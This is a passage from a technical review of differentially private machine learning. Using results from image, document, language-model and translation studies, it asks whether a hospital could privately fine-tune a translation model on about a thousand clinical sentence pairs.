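Noise also makes it harder to tell which setting is best. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, repeated experiments from 11 papers on private image classification. They matched all the original results, but the claimed improvements fully held up on other datasets or networks for only seven of the methods. They warn that a single lucky run can be mistaken for progress. Picking the best of several runs with identical settings also uses the private data, so it adds to the privacy loss.

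### Why a separate validation set is expensive

Trainers usually compare settings on validation notes held out of training. The training notes still lose privacy, because every trial uses them. The validation notes need protection too, since they influence which model the hospital publishes.

If the hospital set aside 106 of its 1,065 notes for validation, the noise in training would rise by about 11%. Suppose it then scored each translation from 0 to 100 and calculated the mean score. One note could move the mean by almost a point, so releasing it at an epsilon of 0.1 with standard Laplace noise would add an average error of about 9 points. With 450,000 validation records, the average error at the same epsilon would be about 0.002 points.

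The hospital could instead run all its trials on notes that it leaves out of the final run. The two privacy losses wouldn't add up, because no note would be used in both. With 200 notes for the trials, however, the noise in each trial would be more than five times as large as with the full corpus, and the best settings from the trials might not suit the final run. The final run would also have about 23% more noise, with only 865 notes left.

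Some of the main studies leave the privacy loss from tuning out of their reported epsilon. Vu and colleagues say so, and the epsilon of about 8 that Sander and colleagues report for ImageNet matches the final run alone. Sander and colleagues' small-batch trials keep the ratio of noise to batch size fixed, which cuts a σ of 2.5 to about 0.02. This is far too little noise to give the trials a meaningful privacy guarantee of their own.

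## How much more data private training needs in practice

In *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues, 2023), a private image classifier needed about 4 to 8 times as many examples at epsilon 8, and 20 to 35 times as many at epsilon 1, to match a non-private one trained on five or ten examples per class. If the same multipliers held for translation, training privately on the hospital's 1,065 notes at epsilon 1 would be like training without privacy on about 30 to 50. These multipliers are averages, and accuracy varied widely between tasks, from about 90% to 5% with 1,000 images at epsilon 1.

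### Image classifiers with 1 to 500 examples per class

The researchers started with a ResNet with 23.5 million parameters and a vision transformer with 85.8 million, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned each network on 1 to 500 images per class from three datasets, both without privacy and at epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. SVHN consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, which look little like the pretraining images.

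They also compared three ways of fine-tuning each network: training only a new final layer, training that layer plus small adapters, and training every weight. The adapters, called FiLM layers, rescale and shift signals inside the network and have only 38,400 parameters in the transformer.

To calculate a multiplier, the researchers took the accuracy of a non-private model trained on 5 or 10 images per class and interpolated between their results to estimate how many images per class a private model needed to match it. At epsilon 1, the average multiplier was about 20 for training only the final layer and 35 for training all weights. The multiplier was similar across all three datasets, at about 30 for epsilon 1 and 6 for epsilon 8.

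This similarity means little for SVHN because the ordinary transformer reached only 15% to 31% accuracy with 5 or 10 images per class, so the private model had a very low target to match. In one case the target was so close to random guessing that the multiplier was 1.

The published accuracies also allow a comparison with ordinary models trained on more data. The table below interpolates the average CIFAR-100 accuracies of the transformer with adapters.

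| Images per class without privacy | Accuracy to match | Images per class needed at epsilon 1 | Multiplier at epsilon 1 | Multiplier at epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.1% | 185 | 37 | 6 |
| 10 | 84.2% | 242 | 24 | 6 |
| 25 | 89.4% | 500 | 20 | 6 |

The multiplier falls at epsilon 1, which fits the earlier theory that the error from privacy shrinks faster than the sampling error as a dataset grows. At epsilon 8, the multiplier stays flat over this range.

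### What 1,000 examples can achieve

Three of the experiments used 1,000 images each, close to the size of the clinical corpus. They had the same epsilon values and the same delta, so the differences between them come from the tasks. These are the accuracies for the transformer with adapters:

| Dataset | Images per class | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 89.6% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
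| SVHN | 100 | 17.0% | 53.4% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 5.1% | 53.3% | 84.2% |

On CIFAR-10, training only the final layer did slightly better at epsilon 1, with 90.6% accuracy. With 1,000 training images, CIFAR-100 has only 10 per class, compared with 100 for CIFAR-10. SVHN has as many images per class as CIFAR-10, but the pretrained network's features are less suited to digits, so it has to learn more from the private data. Even at epsilon 2, accuracy on SVHN was only a little over 20% with 100 images per class.

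Private training can work on SVHN if there is enough data. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports 84% accuracy at epsilon 3 for a network trained with DP-SGD on all 73,257 SVHN training images, without pretraining. It also quotes a DP-SGD result of 56.4% on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 1, using 50,000 images and no pretraining. With a pretrained network, 1,000 images were enough to reach 90%.

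Tobaben and colleagues ran the same comparison on 19 tasks with 1,000 images each. When they trained only the final layer of the ResNet, accuracy on a two-class problem with images of tissue samples fell only from 81.2% without privacy to 77.6% at epsilon 1. On a task with 102 kinds of flower, it fell from 98.4% to 11.3%, but was 89.8% at epsilon 8. On a set of retina images, the classifiers gave the most common diagnosis every time, with or without privacy, so privacy appeared to reduce accuracy by almost nothing.

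Translation is more like the flower task than the tissue task because the model has to choose each word from a vocabulary of many thousands.

The hospital would also need more noise than these experiments used. The researchers set delta to 1/N, which is 0.001 for 1,000 images. An epsilon of 1 requires about twice as much noise at a delta of 10^-8, the value Igamberdiev and colleagues used for the clinical corpus. Delta was larger for smaller datasets, so the smallest experiments also had the weakest guarantees. The reported epsilons leave out the privacy loss from the 20 trial runs that the researchers used to choose settings for each experiment.

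A separate experiment divided 50,000 CIFAR-100 images among 500 simulated users and treated all of a user's images as a single protected record. Training the transformer's final layer at epsilon 8 gave 50.8% accuracy, compared with 84.6% without privacy. Protecting each image separately gave 88.5% with the same number of images and the same epsilon. The training procedures differed in other ways, but the lower accuracy with per-user protection fits the theory that the noise depends on the number of protected records, not on how much data each contains.

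### Training the last layer, adapters or every weight

Without privacy, training every weight gave the best average accuracy over the 19 tasks. With privacy, it gave the worst, and adapters were usually slightly better than the final layer alone. The best choice also depended on how much the network had to change, as these results for the transformer show:

| Task | Epsilon | Final layer | Final layer and adapters | All weights |
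|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 images per class | 1 | 90.6% | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 images per class | 1 | 70.9% | 71.6% | 62.7% |
| SVHN, 500 images per class | 1 | 31.1% | 43.7% | 33.5% |
| SVHN, 500 images per class | 8 | 46.3% | 83.7% | 84.4% |

On SVHN, training only the final layer reached just 52.6% accuracy even without privacy, because it cannot change how the rest of the network processes an image. Adapters can, and training them adds noise to far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning.

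The CIFAR-10 results also help interpret the whole-run noise ratio, √d/(Nμ), which is 83 for the clinical corpus at epsilon 1. With 100 images per class, the ratio is about 0.2 for the final layer and 24 for all weights, yet accuracy differs by only about six points. With 25 images per class, the ratio for all weights is about 80, close to the clinical corpus's. The model still averaged 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, although the three runs varied widely. On SVHN, with the same amount of noise, accuracy was no better than guessing.

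A ratio of 80 therefore does not rule out learning when the pretrained network already separates the classes well. Tobaben and colleagues say their results support Li and colleagues' argument that the number of parameters has little effect. But the poor average for full fine-tuning suggests that extra parameters do some harm, though much less than the length of the noise vector would suggest.

### How much protection the lost accuracy buys

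The same study attacked models trained on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images with LiRA, the shadow-model attack described earlier. For the ResNet with a newly trained final layer, the results were:

| Epsilon | Accuracy | Training images detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 62.8% | 90.4% |
| 8 | 38.9% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 1.9% |

At epsilon 8, the model lost more than a third of its accuracy, and the attack lost most of its power. The detection rate was well below the roughly 40% that Gaussian noise could allow at that epsilon and delta, so a stronger attack might detect more. At epsilon 1, the attack did little better than guessing, but the model was almost useless.

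Models trained without privacy fitted nearly all their training images, even when they did poorly on new ones. At low epsilon, the private models did about equally well on both, because the noise kept them from fitting individual images.

### Skin images and scanned forms

DermaMNIST contains 7,007 small training photographs of skin lesions. Rao and colleagues quote DP-SGD results from 2023 of 68.3% accuracy at epsilon 1, 71.1% at epsilon 4 and 72.6% at epsilon 7.42, compared with 76.2% without privacy. About two thirds of the images show ordinary moles, so a model that always predicted "mole" would score about 67%. Private training kept only about a sixth of the non-private model's improvement over that baseline at epsilon 1, and about three fifths at epsilon 7.42.

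Rao and colleagues report higher scores with their own method, including 76.3% at epsilon 7.42, but the method protects only the images and treats the diagnoses as public. Its privacy proof also assumes that the gradient calculation uses only the network's randomised outputs. The gradients for the weights also depend on the images, so the claimed guarantee may not hold.

Scanned documents are closer to the hospital's notes. In *PrIeD-KIE*, Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to label words in forms, receipts and business documents, for example as a name or a total. Their main model, LayoutLMv3, had been pretrained on 11 million document images and uses the text, its position on the page and the image. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed items and wrong labels.

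| Dataset | Training documents | Protected records | No privacy | Epsilon 20 | Epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUNSD (forms) | 149 | 389 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 78.2 |
| CORD (receipts) | 800 | 840 | 95.6 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| SROIE (receipts) | 626 | 1,601 | 92.5 | 79.7 | 77.2 |
| WildReceipts | 1,267 | 2,204 | 93.0 | 85.9 | 81.0 |
| DOCILE (business documents) | 5,180 | 29,406 | 80.3 | 73.2 | 69.9 |

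A score of 78 from 149 forms is surprisingly good for private training, partly because documents were split into records of up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words). An average form became 2.6 records, and the stated epsilon covers a single record rather than a whole form. Where possible, the researchers also gave models extra training on similar datasets, which they treated as public. In a comparison with longer records, extra training on CORD raised the FUNSD score at epsilon 8 from 68.8 to 72.5. Other datasets lowered it, so not every kind of similarity helped.

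Saifullah and colleagues conclude that the loss from privacy shrinks as datasets grow. The table supports this only loosely, since the loss at epsilon 8 is 12 points on both FUNSD and WildReceipts, despite their difference in size. WildReceipts has 25 kinds of label to FUNSD's four, which may offset that difference.

The trend is clearer for RoBERTa, a language model that takes only text as input. At epsilon 8, it lost 32 points on FUNSD (from 65.6 to 33.9), 21 on CORD and 10 on WildReceipts. But it lost 22 on DOCILE, the largest dataset, so dataset size doesn't fully explain the losses here either. A hospital with only plain text might see a loss as severe as the one on FUNSD.

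Full fine-tuning worked best in these experiments. LoRA, which trains added parameters amounting to about 1% of the model, generally did worse on FUNSD and CORD. This differs from the average result for image tasks with 1,000 examples, so training fewer parameters does not always help on a small dataset.

### Text classification on large and small datasets

Private training has looked more successful in text classification, but mostly with far more data. In separate 2022 papers, Li, Tramèr and colleagues and Yu, Naik and colleagues privately fine-tuned language models to nearly the accuracy of non-private training. Tobaben and colleagues point out that strong results of this kind had come only from relatively large datasets. The film-review experiment described earlier, which lost two points at epsilon 8, also used at least 60,000 examples.

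Researchers have since used datasets close to the hospital's size. *DPZero* (2023) fine-tunes language models on 1,000 examples at epsilons of 2 and 6, for tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions. *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* (2025) uses 512 examples per class at the same epsilons, on tasks with two to six possible labels. In the image experiments, private training was easiest with a few well-represented classes, so success on tasks like these would be weak evidence that it can work for translating a thousand notes.

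### Language models trained from scratch

Without a pretrained model, a private language model needs millions of records. McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in masked words in passages of 512 tokens. They used 18 levels of noise on the averaged gradient, plus runs without noise, for up to 128,000 updates. A privacy accountant then gave the combinations of dataset size, epsilon and batch size that would produce each noise level. From these they predicted the lowest loss for a given dataset, at the point where more computing power stops helping:

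| People, one passage each | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 16 | Epsilon 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

A loss of 7.28 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.07%, compared with about 26% at a loss of 1.36. A model trained on 100,000 people's passages at epsilon 1 has therefore learned very little.

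In several cases, ten times as much data lowers the loss about as much as raising epsilon from 4 to 64. For example, the loss is 4.62 with a million people at epsilon 4, and 4.63 with 100,000 people at epsilon 64. The earlier noise formula predicts this, because the noise depends on N times μ, and μ rises about tenfold when epsilon goes from 4 to 64.

The predictions for small datasets are probably too optimistic. The actual training runs used fresh text throughout, so the predictions assume that each person can supply unlimited text. Training on only 100,000 passages would require repeating them. On the other hand, the best model for that dataset at epsilon 1 was about the smallest the researchers tested, and an even smaller one might do better.

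### Why extra computing power stops helping

At epsilon 1, more computation stops helping at about 10^16 operations with data from 100,000 people, and at about 10^23 with data from a billion. A trainer can use additional operations for larger batches, more updates or more parameters, but each of these eventually stops lowering the loss. Lowering it further then requires data from more people or a higher epsilon.

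Private training also favours smaller models. With 10^22 operations and 100 million people, the best private model has around 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion under ordinary scaling laws. That gap is unusually large. For epsilons between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues typically find the best private model to be 10 to 50 times smaller than the ordinary one. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens processed, and private training gains more from extra tokens than from extra parameters because large batches average out the noise. The usual advice for ordinary training is about 20 tokens per parameter, but the best private runs often use between 1,000 and 100,000.

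By one estimate, training a billion-parameter model well at an epsilon of about 10 could take data from a billion people. The research covers training from scratch and leaves open how private fine-tuning scales.

### VaultGemma

VaultGemma shows what private training from scratch requires at full scale. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with epsilon at most 2 and delta at most 1.1 × 10^-10. Dividing the tokens by the sequence length gives about 12.7 billion protected records (N), so delta is close to 1/N instead of far below it.

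The next table compares VaultGemma with the clinical run at epsilon 1. The last two rows for VaultGemma follow from its published settings.

| | Clinical corpus | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Protected records | 1,065 | About 12.7 billion |
| Epsilon | 1 | 2 |
| Expected batch size | 256 | 517,989 |
| Updates | 125 | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier | 14 | 0.61 |
| Noise-batch ratio | 0.054 | 0.0000012 |
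| Whole-run noise ÷ largest signal | 83 | 0.0001 |

VaultGemma's noise multiplier is low enough that making its batches even larger would have reduced the noise further. Its trainers had plenty of data and were limited by computing power, whereas the hospital is limited by the amount of data it has.

Even with this much data, VaultGemma performs well below non-private models. It correctly answered 51.8% of the school science questions in ARC-Easy and 11.2% of the factual questions in TriviaQA. Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, scored 71.3% and 39.8%. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy does not account for the whole difference. Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier.

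"VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model" also reports a test of whether the model had memorised its training text. The researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some of its training text.

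## Machine translation experiments on large and small corpora

Igamberdiev and colleagues trained private translation models on the 1,065 clinical pairs at epsilons of 1, 5 and 1,000, and all of them scored below 1 BLEU. The same model scored only 5.4 without privacy, so these runs are weak evidence of how much privacy lowers scores on a small corpus. On WMT-16, which has 4.5 million pairs, the score fell from 36.2 without privacy to 19.8 or 2.4 at epsilon 1, depending on how the software formed batches. The calculated noise is too small to explain either drop.

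### The DP-NMT framework and its scores

DP-NMT is open-source software for training translation models with DP-SGD. Its developers found no earlier study that applied DP-SGD to neural machine translation. The closest was a 2021 system in which several parties trained a shared model and added Laplace noise to its parameters.

The main engineering problem was fitting the per-record gradients in memory. The software processed 16 records at a time and added up the gradients until the batch was complete, so one WMT-16 batch of 1,048,576 pairs took 65,536 rounds. The researchers also chose the small version of mT5 to limit memory use. They tried freezing parts of the model, but this saved no memory because their software still computed gradients for the frozen parts.

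They searched over learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01 and maximum sentence lengths from 8 to 64 tokens. They then averaged three runs for WMT-16 and five for each of the smaller corpora. These are the BLEU scores on test data:

| Corpus | Batches | No privacy | Epsilon 1,000 | Epsilon 5 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT-16 (German–English) | Shuffled | 36.19 | 20.86 | 19.24 | 19.83 |
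| WMT-16 (German–English) | Poisson | – | 15.12 | 7.23 | 2.35 |
| Business dialogue (Japanese–English) | Shuffled | 10.09 | 1.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Business dialogue (Japanese–English) | Poisson | – | 1.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Clinical cases (Spanish–English) | Shuffled | 5.42 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Clinical cases (Spanish–English) | Poisson | – | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The non-private score on WMT-16 is a sound reference point. FLAN, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, scored 38.6 on the same language pair. The non-private scores on the small corpora are much less reliable, with standard deviations of 2.75 for business dialogue and 2.41 for clinical cases.

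The paper also reports BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations to compare the meaning of two sentences. Vu and colleagues explain that raw scores are easy to misread because most lie between 0.85 and 0.95. The clinical models' score of 0.78 at epsilon 1 is below that range, although it looks respectable.

### A clinical model that barely worked without privacy

The clinical pairs come from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ClinSpEn*, which includes 202 COVID-19 case reports in English and Spanish. A professional medical translator translated the reports into Spanish, and a clinical expert revised the translations (Neves, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2022, *Findings of the WMT 2022 Biomedical Translation Shared Task*). Of the 202 reports, 50 were released for development and 152 for testing.

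If Igamberdiev and colleagues kept that split, they had about 21 training and validation pairs and about 19 test pairs per report, so each pair is probably a sentence, not a whole note. The training corpus would then describe only about 50 cases, and the stated epsilon would protect a single sentence rather than the patient.

A score of 5.42 is very low for clinical text, even though a score near 100 is unrealistic. Neves and colleagues made French reference translations of other case reports by correcting the output of DeepL, a commercial translation system. DeepL's uncorrected output scored only 42 against the corrected translations of the full reports. A good translation can therefore score about 40, but a score of 5 means that few phrases match.

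The private clinical scores also don't rise consistently with epsilon. With shuffled batches, the weakest guarantee gave the lowest score, 0.03, and an epsilon of 5 gave the highest, 0.80. The calculated ratio of whole-run noise to the largest possible signal falls from 83 at epsilon 1 to below 2 at epsilon 1,000, yet translation did not improve. Something other than noise must also have limited translation quality.

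The paper gives no score for mT5-small before fine-tuning. A model that only copied numbers and drug names from the Spanish text would match some words in the English reference, so a score of 0.5 may mean that the private model learned nothing. Checking this would take little compute, since a private run of 25 epochs on the clinical corpus takes about 11 minutes at the reported 27 seconds per epoch.

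### Why WMT-16 loses 15 points at an epsilon of 1,000

With shuffled batches, the WMT-16 score fell 15.3 points from training without privacy to training at an epsilon of 1,000, but only one more point from 1,000 to 1. For the same batch size and number of updates, an epsilon of 1 requires more than 40 times as much noise as an epsilon of 1,000. If noise had caused the first drop, the score should have fallen much further at an epsilon of 1.

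A flat line like this has also appeared outside translation. *One size does not fit all* (2021), which tested DP-SGD on seven datasets covering five language tasks, mentions earlier work in which a system for finding names in text kept its score at extremely strict epsilons, and calls that result counter-intuitive. For WMT-16, though, the flat line is consistent with the noise calculation, in which the noise over the whole run is only 0.02 times the largest possible signal even at epsilon 1.

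One possible cause of the 15-point loss is the small number of updates. Igamberdiev and colleagues published an example of ordinary training with their code. It uses batches of 16, which gives about 284,000 updates per epoch on WMT-16. The private runs made five updates per epoch, or 125 in total. mT5 has learned to fill in missing text in many languages but not to translate, and 125 updates may be too few to teach it to translate.

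In theory, smaller batches would help. With an eighth of the batch size, the same 25 epochs would give 875 updates, and the noise multiplier at epsilon 1 would fall from about 13 to 4.3, while the total noise over the run would hardly change. But the researchers report that batches of 1,048,576 worked best in their search. This is evidence against this explanation, unless other settings, such as the learning rate, suited only the large batches.

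Clipping is the other main possible cause, because it changes the direction of the average gradient at every epsilon. A run with clipping and 125 updates but no noise would measure the combined loss from clipping and short training. A second run that also removed clipping would separate the two effects. The paper reports neither run.

### The gap between shuffling and Poisson sampling

At epsilon 1 on WMT-16, shuffled batches scored 17 points higher than Poisson sampling. The weaker privacy guarantee of the shuffled runs explains little of this gap, because their true epsilon is at most about 2 and Poisson sampling scored only 7.23 even at epsilon 5.

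Igamberdiev and colleagues suggest that Poisson sampling may draw some pairs more often than others, so the model misses useful examples at some stages of training. This is unlikely with such large batches. Each pair enters about 29 of the 125 batches, give or take 5, and has a negligible chance of never appearing. The average of a million gradients also barely depends on which pairs are drawn. At the same noise level, the two methods should produce almost the same model.

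The paper's other suggestion, that Poisson sampling needs more tuning, is more plausible. A third possibility is that the Poisson runs received more noise than intended. Their scores fall steadily as epsilon falls, which excess noise would cause.

The paper is inconsistent about how it adds noise. Its appendix shows noise added separately for every record, but the main text suggests that noise is drawn once per batch, since it describes building up the full batch first and warns against rescaling gradients before adding noise.

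The public instructions provide similar but inconclusive evidence. Their example commands use a noise multiplier of 13.18 for both kinds of batch. That is almost exactly what epsilon 1 requires on WMT-16 with one noise draw per batch, so the researchers probably calculated their noise on that basis. However, the commands don't show where the training code draws the noise.

If the code drew noise separately for every record, a WMT-16 batch would receive 1,024 times the intended amount of noise, and the whole-run ratio at epsilon 1 would rise from 0.02 to about 20. One draw per 16 records would raise it to about 5. Neither ratio fits the flat scores of the shuffled runs, so those runs almost certainly used a single draw per batch. Extra draws could explain the Poisson scores, but so could an unsuitable learning rate.

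This uncertainty matters because only the Poisson runs use sampling that matches the reported epsilon. If the model really scores 2.35 BLEU at an epsilon of 1, then even 4.5 million sentence pairs are not enough for it. If the true score is close to 20, a large corpus makes strong privacy practical, and most of the remaining loss might be recoverable.

### Corpus size, language and subject change together

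The three corpora differ in language and vocabulary as well as size. Japanese is much further from English than German or Spanish is, and the clinical cases are full of medical terms. Training on random samples of 1,065 and 22,051 pairs from WMT-16 would isolate the effect of size, but Igamberdiev and colleagues did not run that experiment.

Later results from the same group suggest that the language pair and the type of text matter a great deal. Vu and colleagues used the DP-NMT software to fine-tune mLongT5, a relative of mT5 built for long texts. When they protected each sentence separately, they trained on these corpora:

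| Corpus | Content | Training sentences |
|---|---|---|
| MAIA | German–English customer support | 13,380 |
| Business dialogue | Japanese–English conversations | 20,000 |
| Europarl | German–English parliamentary speeches | 1,454,229 |

The model scored about 35 BLEU on MAIA at epsilon 10, even though MAIA has the fewest sentences. The calculated noise-to-signal ratio for that run is about 1.4, assuming that mLongT5 has roughly 600 million parameters. In the earlier DP-NMT experiments, the business dialogue run at epsilon 5 had a similar ratio, about 1, but scored only 0.06.

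However, MAIA is an unusually easy corpus. Customer support agents repeat the same polite formulas, and every sentence starts with a label such as "Agent" or "Customer". Some lines on the German side are already in English, including a greeting that a model could copy. A private model that reaches a BLEU score of 35 on such text may not translate clinical notes equally well.

The success also did not extend to strong privacy. At epsilon 1, the MAIA model no longer beat a model first trained to translate on public data, and the sentence model for business dialogue scored exactly zero on a version of BERTScore rescaled so that unrelated sentences score about zero.

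Vu and colleagues also supplied the baseline that the first study lacked. They trained a model on public translations, tested it on business dialogue, and then continued training it privately on whole conversations. Its rescaled BERTScore was about 0.38 both before and after private training at epsilon 1, so by this measure the private data added nothing.

### Why translation loses more than classification

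A classifier predicts one label per record, while a translation model predicts every token of its output in turn. BLEU also counts matching sequences of up to four words, so errors reduce the score quickly. If each word of a translation matches the reference independently with probability p, the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are p, p², p³ and p⁴. BLEU takes their geometric mean, so a translation of the right length scores 100 × p^2.5.

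| Matching words | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 90% | 77 |
| 70% | 41 |
| 50% | 18 |
| 30% | 5 |
| 10% | 0.3 |

By this rough conversion, the share of words matched fell from about two thirds to about half for the shuffled WMT-16 model, and from about 31% to 12% for the clinical model. A translation model that has learned nothing scores close to zero, whereas a two-label classifier in the same state is right about half the time when the labels are equally common.

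Mistakes also affect later output, because the model uses its own earlier output as input. On Europarl, the model trained at epsilon 1 got stuck in a loop on one sentence, repeating "the Member States of the Member States".

Privately trained models can mistranslate rare terms even when they preserve the rest of the sentence. In that example, the non-private model correctly wrote that "the Freedom Party" welcomed steps against money laundering. The private models wrote "the freedoms" at epsilons of 3,130 and 313, and "the liberty" at 10. As epsilon fell, "money laundering" became "money washing", then "fraud", and was then omitted. One sentence is weak evidence, but the errors are consistent with the limits on learning rare terms described earlier, and they occurred even with 1.45 million training sentences.

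Clipping also gives each word in a translation less influence than a label in a classification task. DP-SGD clips one gradient per record, and for a translation that gradient combines the errors on every output token. If a sentence has 30 output tokens whose gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions, each token contributes a length of only about 0.18C after clipping to length C. A single classification label could contribute the full C. The ordinary words in a sentence therefore reduce how much the model can learn from a new drug name in it.

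mT5-small's large vocabulary creates a further problem. The model stores two rows of 512 numbers for each of about 250,000 tokens, one for input and one for output, and these rows make up roughly 256 million of its 300 million parameters. The clinical corpus probably uses fewer than 10,000 different tokens, but DP-SGD adds noise to every row, because leaving unused rows unchanged would reveal which words the notes contain. The noise can therefore damage the pretrained values for a word that is absent from the private data but appears in a later patient's note.

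Private text generation is still possible. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 to turn table entries into short descriptions at epsilons of 3 and 8. GPT-2 could already write English, so it mainly had to learn which facts to mention and in what form, whereas mT5-small had to learn translation itself from the private data.

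Dialogue summarisation falls somewhere in between. *Assessing Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2023) tested DP-SGD on SAMSum, which has about 14,700 training dialogues with summaries. It measured quality with ROUGE-L, a 0 to 100 score based on the longest series of words that a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary.

| Epsilon | ROUGE-L | Success of membership inference (50 = guessing) |
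|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 37.4 | 65.8 |
| 200 | 37.2 | 64.1 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 54.5 |
| 8 | 27.3 | 50.5 |

The summariser kept almost three quarters of its score at epsilon 8, despite having fewer records than the Japanese–English corpus. Translation quality on that corpus had collapsed at epsilon 5. ROUGE-L is less strict than BLEU because matching words need not be adjacent. Even so, the comparison suggests that a small private corpus can support some text generation if the model starts close enough to the task.

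### Private translation since DP-NMT

Igamberdiev and colleagues concluded that researchers need to study DP-SGD on "very small datasets in order to reach more meaningful" epsilon values. They also warned against using such methods for now in services that handle real personal data, partly because one person's information can appear in several records.

Apart from Vu and colleagues, few researchers seem to have answered that call for translation. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use DP-SGD to train a large language model for translation, or to repeat the clinical experiment with a stronger model. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Machine Translation at the Inference Stage* (2026) addresses a different risk, the exposure of text that users submit to a finished translation system, so its methods would not protect patients whose notes were in the training data.

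Non-private experiments on medical text show that better starting models are available. *MedCOD* (2025) tested 14-billion-parameter language models on English-to-Spanish medical translation. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 scored 31.2 BLEU and Phi-4 scored 18.8. Fine-tuning without differential privacy raised Phi-4's score to 42.5. These scores are not directly comparable with those from the clinical experiment, which used different test data and a different translation direction, but a model that starts at 31 BLEU has far less to learn from the hospital's notes than one that starts near zero.

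Such a model can be a dedicated translation model rather than a general-purpose chatbot. *Domain-Specific Translation with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) compared models on English-to-Portuguese medical text. Without fine-tuning, the best model of up to about 8 billion parameters was NLLB-200, Meta's translation model with 3.3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on medical text, it also beat a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

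Software is no longer the main obstacle to training these models with differential privacy. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a library with examples of fine-tuning Gemma models this way. A hospital could adapt these examples to translation, although larger models need more memory for per-record gradients.

Private training would improve these models less, and the gain would be harder to detect. If a model scores 31 both before and after private training, its translations may be useful, but training on the private notes has not measurably improved them. The score before private training is therefore even more important for a strong model than it was for mT5-small.

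BLEU may also miss the most dangerous errors. The titles of two recent papers, *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), indicate broader problems with private text generation. Hallucinations are fluent but false statements. In a translated case note, replacing one drug with another might lower the BLEU score by only a few points, yet it could do more harm than a visibly broken sentence that a doctor would know to ignore.

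## Protecting a sentence, a document or a person

The MAIA corpus of customer support has 13,380 training sentences but only 355 conversations. Using DP-SGD to protect each conversation rather than each sentence comes closer to protecting a customer, but it reduces N from 13,380 to 355. The same epsilon then requires about 38 times as much noise on the averaged gradient.

Vu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conversation in which a customer's name appears in one of the customer's own lines and again in one of the agent's. (The published corpus has placeholders, which the researchers filled with the same made-up name throughout each conversation.) Sentence-level privacy limits the effect of removing either line while the other stays in the training data. The customer cares about the effect of removing both lines and the rest of the call.

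The next table shows how the choice of unit changes the ratio of whole-run noise to the largest possible signal. It uses the earlier formula, √d/(Nμ), with a delta of 10^-8 and about 600 million trained parameters.

| Corpus | Training sentences | Training documents | Ratio at epsilon 1, protecting sentences | Ratio at epsilon 1, protecting documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business dialogue | 20,000 | 670 | 6 | 190 |
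| MAIA | 13,380 | 355 | 9 | 350 |
| Europarl | 1,454,229 | 143,706 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

If the hospital's 1,065 sentence pairs come from about 50 case reports, as seems likely for the clinical corpus, protecting each case instead of each pair also raises the hospital's ratio, from 83 to about 1,800.

### Translation quality with each unit

Vu and colleagues trained mLongT5 with sentence-level and document-level privacy at matching epsilons. For the document runs, they joined all the utterances of a conversation or speech into one record of up to about 1,600 tokens. Sentence records had at most 64 or 128 tokens. The private document runs lasted 100 epochs, compared with 15 to 30 for sentences.

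On single sentences from MAIA, none of the document models came close to the sentence model's 35 BLEU at epsilon 10. On business dialogue, the sentence model scored about 10 BLEU points higher than the best document model at epsilons above 10. Sentence and document models did almost equally well on Europarl without differential privacy, but the document model trained directly on Europarl failed at every epsilon. At an epsilon of 3,130, its output for one test sentence repeated the speaker's name dozens of times.

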